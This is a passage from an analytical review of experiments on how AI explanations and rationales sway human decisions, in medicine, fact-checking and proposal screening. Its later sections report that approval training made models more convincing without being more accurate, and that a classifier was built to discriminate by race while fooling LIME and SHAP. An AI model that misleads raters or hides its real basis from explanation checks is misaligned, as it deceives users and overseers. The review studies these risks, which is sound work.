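|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
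| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, giving reasons led to a loss of 6.6 points in the group that saw probabilities and 3.1 points in the group that saw one drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplify the harm, because the reasons turn an uncertain recommendation into a convincing story. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 (calculated from the published standard errors), so chance could easily explain the difference. The larger loss is statistically significant and the smaller one is not, but that doesn't show that the two differ.

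In the table, probabilities also appear to have been useful when the system was wrong. Students who saw probabilities and reasons gave the right drug 11.6%, slightly more than the 10.4% from students who saw one drug and no reasons, probably because the second drug displayed was sometimes the right one. A clinician who reads "30% fenofibrate" learns which alternative to consider, although Khanna and colleagues treat the two displays as carrying the same information. The drawback is that she trusts right advice a little less.

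### Which students the reasons helped

Khanna and colleagues also divided the students into quarters by the accuracy of their first answers. Their results give a break-even accuracy for each quarter.

| Students, by accuracy of first answers | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 5.2 | 2.6 | 33% |
| Second quarter | 9.0 | 4.6 | 34% |
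| Third quarter | 4.2 | 5.2 | 55% |
| Highest quarter | 4.2 | 10.0 | 70% |

The reasons barely helped the most accurate students, even when the system was right 73% of the time. The estimates for single quarters of the students are imprecise, but the decision-accuracy formula predicts this pattern, because students who know more have more right answers that the reasons could lead them to abandon.

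Khanna and colleagues argue for selective explanations from results like these, but on their figures, showing reasons to everyone is better. They calculate that showing reasons only to the less accurate half of clinicians would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing them to everyone. But the 4.7 points are the average gain among the clinicians who would see the reasons. The other half would gain nothing, so the average gain over all clinicians is about 2.3 points. Only one of four subgroups, accurate students with low confidence, had a net loss from the reasons, of 0.7 points with a standard error of roughly 1.9.

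The paper's alternative, showing reasons only when the system is confident, seems to have the same problem, since the system would still show them in about half of cases. It was right in 74.4% of those cases, compared with 73.4% overall, so its confidence was a poor guide to when its reasons would help. The paper's dollar estimates also look wrong. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 per error, comes to about $182 billion a year, not the published $1.82 billion.

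### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked whether people without medical training respond to reasons in the same way. Their 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless nevus. An image classifier gave its own verdict, which was right for exactly 10 of each person's 12 images. The researchers randomly varied what came with the verdict:

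- only the classifier's confidence
- a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced it
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, generated the written explanations. It was given a diagnosis made by a separate classifier and wrote reasons for it. The explanations were therefore post-hoc, and could match how the classifier reached the diagnosis only by coincidence.

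| Shown with the verdict | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These are percentage-point changes from participants' results without AI. The effect of the written explanation itself is the last row minus the first, a gain of 4.8 points when the classifier was right and a loss of 6.5 when it was wrong.

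The figures come from the preprint. The final article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a different title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account by the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI, gives the effects of written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%", which agrees with the preprint.

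To help more than using no AI, a classifier needs to be 63% accurate if it shows only its confidence, 62% with a heat map, and 61% with either similar images or a written explanation. These thresholds are almost identical, although people followed the classifier far more often with a written explanation than with confidence only. We would expect this if richer explanations increase people's willingness to follow right and wrong verdicts in about the same proportion. None of the formats seems to have made lay people noticeably better at telling when the classifier was wrong.

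Xu and colleagues also had three dermatologists rate the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right, a poor written explanation still helped participants about 12 points more than a poor heat map and about 9 points more than a poor set of similar images. Lay people were apparently responding to something other than medical quality. In one case, the classifier labeled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the claim that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely included invented clinical signs. More often, they cited real warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see, which a lay reader would struggle to dispute.

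The average improvement also came mostly from harmless moles. AI assistance raised accuracy by 11.1 points on those and by 6.1 points overall. Since half the images showed melanomas, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point. Recognizing a harmless mole spares people worry, but missing a melanoma can be fatal, and the system did little to prevent that.

### Physicians and the limits of resilience

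In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than those made by Xu and colleagues, who call the physicians resilient, and Columbia DBMI, which describes clinical expertise as a "firewall" against bad advice. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The lay participants started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Their question also had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong verdict was automatically right, whereas a physician who rejected a wrong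 diagnosis still had to find the right one among hundreds.

The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but even with its help, their first diagnosis was right only 33% of the time. The right disease was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. This caution protects them when the AI is wrong, but it also means they benefit less when the AI is right.

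Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right on some of the images the AI got right and on none that it got wrong. Students were deferential more often than physicians, by an estimated 6.7 percentage points (95% CI 0.4 to 13.0). However, people can meet this definition through ignorance rather than deference. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have about a three-in-four chance of missing every image the AI missed, and could then count as deferential. Students know less dermatology, so they would meet the definition more often even if they relied on the AI no more than physicians did.

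Written explanations helped physicians less than lay people. They raised physicians' first-diagnosis accuracy by 17.7 points, about 8 points less than the prediction alone did. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT News article, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but in the preprint the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI, even when the AI was wrong.

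Specialists may benefit from explanations that suit their training. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI support alone and 82.7% when it included explanations. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. An earlier study of the same kind of system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, though greater confidence is useful only if it rises more for right diagnoses than for wrong ones.

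### Why knowledge can help or hurt

Xu's and Khanna's results seem to conflict on whether expertise protects people from misleading reasons. In Khanna's experiment, such reasons hurt the most accurate students most, while in Xu's experiments they hurt lay people a great deal and physicians hardly at all. Khanna and colleagues even predict that busy physicians would be easier to mislead than the students they tested.

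The two results are compatible, because knowledge changes two terms in the decision-accuracy formula. A knowledgeable person is more likely to find the right answer when the system is wrong, which raises $h_w$ and gives bad advice more correct answers to overturn. She is also better at recognising bad advice, which lowers $a_w$ and makes her less likely to abandon a correct answer. Khanna's accurate students knew enough to choose the right drug, but apparently not enough to keep that choice after reading a fluent paragraph against it. Xu's physicians rarely knew the diagnosis, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a doctor who does know it reads a persuasive argument for a different one.

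Xu's explanation, as Zewe reports it, is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, whereas a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible and fits the students' lack of experience. If this is right, the relevant skill is specific to the case. The clinician with the lipid patient may check a statin recommendation like an expert, then read an explanation of an unusual rash much as a lay person would.

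### Who answers first

If people protect themselves by forming an opinion first, it should matter whether they decide before or after seeing the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues tested this in both experiments. Half the participants decided alone and then saw the prediction. The other half saw the prediction first, decided, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden.

Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. According to the abstract, however, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and Columbia DBMI reports that this order made even physicians more deferential. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who saw written explanations.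 The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of format and order, about 19 per combination, so this increase amounts to three or four physicians. It also relies on the same flawed measure of deference.

Asking people for their own opinion before they consult the AI is still a reasonable precaution. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of rearrest predictions also gave it some support, and it takes little effort in most settings. A clinician, for example, can write down "atorvastatin" before opening the chat window. But this experiment does not show that recording an opinion first prevents errors.

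### Reasons for rejecting an innovation

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment outside medicine on how rationales affect people who screen proposals quickly. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations, making about 3,000 decisions. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw its recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

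Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, judged against in-depth expert evaluations. Adding the rationale made screeners follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. Screeners were most likely to follow the AI when it advised rejection, and the rationales may have led them to reject more of the proposals that experts considered promising.

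A wrong rejection is harder to correct than a wrong acceptance. If a weak proposal passes the first round, someone will examine it again in the next. A good proposal that fails usually gets no second review, so the organisation doesn't find out what it lost. Similarly, the loan officer can see which of her borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. When reasons make people follow the system more, the extra mistakes may therefore be the ones hardest to notice.

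### Applying the break-even formula

As noted earlier, the break-even accuracy for written reasons in Khanna's experiment was about 44%. For Xu's lay participants, it was 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. Both systems' accuracy was well above break-even, so the reasons helped on average.

Both break-even points are rough. A separate regression analysis by Khanna and colleagues found a gain of 6.0 points and a loss of 4.4, with a 95% confidence interval for the loss from 0.3 to 8.6. If the gain is held fixed, the break-even point could be anywhere from 5% to 59%. Xu and colleagues' adjusted estimate of the extra loss from written explanations is 4.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 6% to 66%.

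The formula also treats the gain and the loss as fixed while accuracy changes, and they probably would not stay fixed.

- People adjust to the system. Someone who learns that it is right 95% of the time may accept nearly every answer without reading the reasons, so both the gain and the loss would shrink towards zero.
- The remaining errors change. A more accurate system tends to fail on cases that are hard for the reader too, which would lower the break-even point. An attacker who targets cases that the reader would otherwise get right would raise it.
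- The readers differ, as the four quarters of Khanna's students show.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If losing a decision to misleading reasons does twice as much harm as gaining one does good, the break-even points rise to about 61% for the students and 73% for the lay participants. A hospital that wants to use the formula would have to measure the gain and the loss with its own staff and system, and decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

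### What the combined evidence adds

People in these experiments generally did worse with the system than the system did alone. Khanna's students did almost as well as GPT-4o, but Xu's lay participants averaged 75.8% accuracy with a classifier that was right 83.3% of the time. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier medical studies with the same result, one of radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI and one of physicians making diagnoses with a language model.

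This is also the usual result in a much larger body of research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to beat both partners when the person alone outperformed the AI, perhaps because such people are better at knowing when to overrule it. Providing explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference.

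That last result fits the experiments with written reasons, where gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice partly cancelled out. Two large, opposite effects can average to zero, so a meta-analysis that does not separate right from wrong advice cannot show whether explanations are harmless. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues included also predate the widespread use of language models, and their explanations were often heat maps or lists of influential features. In Xu's experiment with lay people, written reasons changed decisions more than either heat maps or similar images did.

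### What a single session cannot show

Every lay participant in Xu's experiment saw ten right verdicts and two wrong ones. This makes the groups easy to compare, but the result for wrong advice with written explanations rests on about 310 decisions. The images came from a pool of only 82, and the classifier must have got few of those wrong, so a handful of especially confusing moles could have influenced the result.

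Error rates vary in practice, and people may adjust to them over time. A clinician who uses a system for a year may learn that it handles lipids well and rashes badly, or she may stop checking after hundreds of right answers. These would change her decisions in opposite directions, but a session of 12 or 15 cases is too short to show either. Khanna's students learned the right answer after each question, which clinicians rarely do because, for example, a patient who takes the wrong lipid drug may feel well for years.

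The experiments also removed most of the ways people ordinarily catch mistakes. Xu's physicians had only a photograph and could not examine or question the patient. Khanna's students could not look up a guideline or order another test. In practice, these checks may limit the harm from a misleading rationale, unless it makes the clinician so sure of her answer that she skips them. On the other hand, participants may have read the rationales more carefully than a clinician would at the end of a long shift, because they knew researchers were studying their decisions and Khanna's students earned money for accuracy.

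The systems in these experiments also made their mistakes by accident, so a manipulator might cause the same readers larger losses than the 4.9 and 6.5 points measured.

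## Experiments on whether readers can find the flaw in a rationale

The misleading reasons in Khanna's and Xu's experiments did harm because readers accepted them. The experiments recorded people's decisions, so they cannot show whether readers missed the flaws or noticed them and followed the advice anyway. Other researchers have asked readers directly whether the reasoning contains an error or whether the answer is wrong.

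These experiments need to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of flawed rationales in which readers report an error, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound rationales in which they do. The detection rate isn't enough by itself, because a reader who reports an error in every rationale would score 100% without telling flawed rationales from sound ones.

### Planted errors

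Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in rationales for moral verdicts. They took 400 scenarios, each an image with a short text, from a collection in which annotators had judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasons, and the researchers checked that these were complete, consistent and true to the image. They left some rationales clean and altered the others in one of three ways:

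- An omission removes a step that the verdict depends on.
- A contradiction makes one step conflict with another.
- An invention adds a detail that appears in neither the image nor the text.

Each of the 800 participants saw one scenario with one rationale and one verdict. The verdict differed from the annotators' judgment half the time. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

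| Rationale | Reported an error | Reported, verdict right | Reported, verdict wrong | Agreement, verdict right | Agreement, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Participants reported errors 54 points more often for contradictions than for clean rationales, and 51 points more often for inventions. The difference was only 24 points for omissions.

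Participants also reported many more errors when the verdict was wrong, but this does not mean that they read more carefully, because false alarms on clean rationales rose too, from 4% to 27%. The gap in reported errors between flawed and clean rationales stayed about the same. For contradictions, it was 51 percentage points with right verdicts and 55 with wrong ones. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of faulty reasoning. That inference is sensible, since an argument for a wrong conclusion should contain a mistake somewhere, but it depends largely on the reader's own opinion of the verdict, so a clinician with no opinion about a rash could not use it.

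Noticing flaws did not help these readers judge the verdicts, and could not have, because the researchers planted errors equally often in the rationales for right and wrong verdicts. Contradictions mainly reduced readers' agreement with right verdicts, which fell from an average of 5.86 to 4.62. Agreement with wrong verdicts was already low and barely changed.

Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as those who read a rationale without one. Participants who reported the error gave much lower ratings. Missing the error may have kept trust high, or people who already liked the verdict may have checked the rationale less carefully. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

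The detection rates probably overstate how often people notice errors in ordinary reading, because participants learned from the question that there might be one. But the participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and a clinician about to sign a prescription has more reason to look for errors.

### Missing steps

Readers can find a contradiction from the text alone, but to notice an omission they must know what should be there. A clinician who had not just read the list of options could finish the atorvastatin rationale without noticing that rosuvastatin was left out.

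AI models have the same difficulty. When Park and colleagues asked six models the question they had asked people, the models detected 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions. In a separate comparison of prompts, a general question about errors caught 31% of omissions, while a prompt that defined the three types of error caught 79%, both with a 20% false-alarm rate. Asking specifically for missing premises caught 90% but raised false alarms to 50%.

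People might also do better if asked a more specific question. Asking a clinician "Does this say why atorvastatin is better than each of the other four drugs?" gives them something to look for, unlike asking "Is anything wrong here?" Park and colleagues did not test this.

They also report that omissions are the most common error in model-written rationales that no researcher has edited, at 56–68%. If this is true, readers are worst at finding the errors they meet most often. The evidence for this is thin. The paper also reports that 19–26% of GPT-5.2's rationales contain an error, so the 56–68% is presumably a share of errors, not of rationales. The prompt used to label these errors also flagged 20% of the rationales that people had certified as clean, which is close to the rate for GPT-5.2's. Two annotators agreed with 92% of a sample of the labels, so the labels are not all noise, but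 some of the missing steps may be ones that any reader would fill in, such as that hitting a stranger hurts him.

### The false-trust rate

Palod and colleagues asked people whether the answer was right, because finding a flaw in the reasoning is only a means of judging that. The 125 participants had finished high school, and each judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of them could solve the problems themselves. The model had answered half of the problems correctly, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

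The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing for the answer, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it. A different model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

The main measure is the false-trust rate:

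$$\text{false-trust rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust rate | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
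| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The false-trust rate can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Readers of the one-sided explanation accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, up from 54.2% with the answer alone, but their false-trust rate was lower because their acceptance of right answers rose even more. The rate also depends on the system's accuracy. If these readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a system that was right 90% of the time, their false-trust rate would drop from 43.9% to 8%. The share of wrong answers accepted is the more useful measure for assessing the risk of manipulation.

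In the results, every kind of explanation lowered the false-trust rate, although the introduction claims that traces significantly increased false trust. The results also do not support the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. They judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. The abstract's description fits the one-sided explanation better, but even that raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

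None of these differences is well established. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Only two of the twelve comparisons of people's judgements were statistically significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high for readers of one-sided explanations as for readers of two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and people who saw only the answer judged less accurately than those who saw both sides (p = 0.032). All twelve comparisons are with the two-sided group, so none compares people who saw the trace with people who saw only the answer.

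Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants who found the trace helpful accepted 87% of answers, and those who found it unhelpful accepted 36%. But finding the trace unhelpful was only a weak sign that the answer was wrong. The published percentages imply that about 56% of answers were wrong when participants found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful.

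### Arguments on both sides

A two-sided explanation could help because it is harder to argue against a right answer than against a wrong one. In one of Palod's examples, R1 has correctly evaluated an integral. The case against its answer lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as treating an even function as odd, but doesn't point to any step where R1 made one. A reader who can't do the calculus may still be able to tell that these objections are hypothetical. If R1 had made a mistake, a model capable of finding it could have named it in the case against.

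For the lipid patient, a two-sided explanation of fenofibrate would have to mention that statins have better evidence for preventing heart attacks. A one-sided explanation would leave this out, so the two-sided format addresses the omissions that readers find hardest to notice. It would help less against a supplier who controlled the system, since he could have it write a weak case against his own drug.

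Doubt can make people's judgments less accurate when the system is usually right. Suppose people kept the acceptance rates in the table but used a system that was right 80% of the time. They would judge 69% of answers correctly with the trace, 68% with the one-sided explanation, 65% with the two-sided one and 57% with the answer alone. If they accepted every answer, they would be correct 80% of the time. The two-sided explanation would do better than the trace only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a dangerous drug but is less likely for a film recommendation.

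### Sources and contradictions

Readers who cannot judge an argument may still be able to check its facts. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links to sources help. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

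| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both. Adding only sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so sources would improve decisions regardless of how accurate the AI system is.

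Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection. It raised agreement by 6.5 points when Theta was right and by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 57%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5% when there were no sources. People who click may be more careful in general, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Those who opened a source still answered incorrectly nearly two thirds of the time, although the links were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer more credible without giving readers any way to catch the error.

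Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. Given a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask when there was no explanation, but only 28% did when there was one.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so readers could have treated any contradiction in this set as a sign of error. They still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, and with only three questions the difference could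 partly reflect how plausible the wrong answers were. Still, the result suggests that the share of Park's participants who reported contradictions when asked, 69%, is a poor guide to how many readers would act on one.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses included an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and wrong ones 5.51. This supports the assumption in Khanna and colleagues' model that explanations for right and wrong answers are equal in quality. However, the researchers told a model which answer to defend, and a model that reaches a wrong answer by itself may defend it less smoothly.

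### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how sure the rationale sounded by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "clearly" and "without doubt" to others. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged rationales, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but their trust in the system hardly changed.

These percentages seem to include the clean rationales, because they average about 46%, while the detection rate for the three kinds of flawed rationale averages 58%. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would not harm readers. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect among omissions, so confident wording probably hides some real errors of a kind that readers already tend to miss.

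Explicit statements of certainty had a broader effect in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The 68 participants checked facts with an AI system whose rationale ended with a statement that it was very certain, a statement that it was hesitant, or neither. Participants accepted the answer 96% of the time after the certain statement, 91% with no statement and 84% after the hesitant one. Their trust followed the same pattern. Park's subtler changes did not affect trust, perhaps because people can easily overlook "clearly" in the middle of a paragraph.

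Sun and colleagues also planted errors in half of the rationales, which lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. In their published example, the system correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its rationale places the city in California. Rejecting the answer because of that error would be a mistake. If the other items were like this one, the experiment shows that people react to bad reasons and to stated certainty, but it doesn't measure overreliance.

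A 12-point swing in acceptance would be useful if systems sounded sure only when they were right, but GPT-5.1 was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong in the tests of users who push back. A statement of certainty based on its confidence score would make people more willing to accept nearly all its answers. Random hesitation would be no better, since it would put readers off right answers as often as wrong ones.

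### Formats shown to radiologists

The participants in the experiments above were lay people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

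Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped physicians identify and correct the model's mistakes.

The comparison does not establish that, because the advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a brief diagnosis and 65% when it had to put one diagnosis at the top of a list. In the worked example of the decision-accuracy formula, each extra point of system accuracy raised the accuracy of the clinician who saw only the answer by 0.58 points. At that rate, better advice alone would account for about 3 points of the 7.2-point gap with the brief diagnosis and nearly 9 points of the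 9.7-point gap with the list.

The advantage over the other two formats was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background (p = 0.081 and p = 0.325). The study therefore provides good evidence only that step-by-step advice is better than no advice.

GPT-4's list of five possible diagnoses is similar to a two-sided explanation, since it shows the reader what else the answer could be. The list included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, but radiologists who had it did little better than those working alone. Showing alternatives apparently does not help much if the reader cannot tell which to prefer.

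### The cost of checking

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from experiments in which checking was easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. They start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit. On their account, a reader who accepts a wrong answer has often decided that engaging with the explanation isn't worth the effort.

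When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check, people overrelied on the AI less than when they saw the answer alone. When checking took as much work as solving the maze, the explanation made little difference. Larger rewards for being right also reduced overreliance. These results are a stronger kind of evidence for Fok and Weld's verifiability argument than their table of past studies, because the researchers here set the difficulty of checking in advance.

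Many explanations may fail to help because checking them takes too much skill or effort. In Palod's experiment, a participant checking R1's integral from its trace had to follow calculus she could not do. Opening a link takes less effort, but most of Kim's participants did not think it was worthwhile for a question about Brazil.

A clinician has good reason to stop checking an AI system's recommendations as the system becomes more accurate, and a manipulator can rely on that. Suppose each check takes her five minutes and her checks expose half of the wrong recommendations. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, she catches one error per ten checks, or one per 50 minutes of work. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she catches one per 200 minutes. A rationale that cut each check to one minute would reduce the 200 minutes to 40.

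Another approach is to force people to think, which *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls cognitive forcing. The study tested making people wait for the AI's suggestion, making them ask for it, and having them decide before they saw it, which the previous section discussed. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the designs may do little for the readers who need them.

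Later results are less encouraging. Sun and colleagues compared rationales that appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button, and found no significant differences in trust or acceptance. This is a weak test, because their groups had only 22 or 23 people and they delayed the rationale, whereas Buçinca and colleagues delayed the suggestion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested several interventions with language models. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, these reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance, so people also rejected more good advice. A design that only slows people down or makes them warier can lower $a_w$, but will probably lower $a_c$ too. To widen the gap between the two, a design has to give people something they can check.

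### Training for approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings, rewarding the responses that raters prefer. This improves the answers only as far as raters can tell good ones from bad. If $c$ is the share of right answers that raters approve and $m$ the share of wrong ones, a system with accuracy $p$ wins approval at the rate

$$pc + (1-p)m.$$

Training can raise this rate by making the system right more often, which is what the developer wants. It can also raise $m$ by making wrong answers more convincing, which may be easier on hard questions.

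In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human approval to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave people a few minutes to judge each response. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had instructed these models to deceive, whereas other experiments use deliberately misleading rationales.

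The models in Wen's test are old by now, and developers have since changed their methods, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) later found that training models to sound warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more inclined to agree with the user. This adds to the worry about training for approval, but the study measured the models' errors and not whether readers could catch them, so it does not repeat Wen's test.

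Palod's experiment, which involved no training, shows why raters would favour the wrong kind of explanation. All five groups saw answers that were right half the time. Adding a one-sided explanation raised the share that people judged correct from 57.3% to 66.0%, and people rated it helpful in 83% of responses, the highest figure for any format. With the two-sided explanation, that share stayed at 57.3%, although readers judged the answers more accurately. A developer who trained on approval would reward the format that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

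Rewarding only right answers avoids this problem when there is an answer key, as there is for maths and exam questions. But the reward then doesn't depend on the reasons, which probably explains the mismatches between trace and answer that Zhao and colleagues found.

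## Experiments with rationales written to mislead

Training for approval can make wrong answers convincing without anyone intending it. An attacker does this deliberately, by supporting a wrong answer with reasons chosen to make the reader accept it. Khanna and colleagues found that reasons given for wrong answers do harm even when they aren't written to mislead, so an experiment on attacks should ideally measure how much more harm deliberately misleading reasons do.

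### From hidden features to free text

Research on misleading explanations began before language models were common. In 2020, an explanation of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, often listed the features that had most influenced its decision, such as an applicant's income. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimated that influence by running the classifier on many artificial variants of a case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a classifier could discriminate by race on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that both methods attributed its decisions to harmless features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied readers in *"How do I fool you?"* and found that misleading explanations could win experts' trust in a biased model.

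Those attacks undermined faithfulness by hiding how a model worked. A lender who conceals the use of race may still predict correctly whether an applicant will repay. The newer experiments use free text to defend a specific wrong answer, which misleads the reader about the case she is judging.

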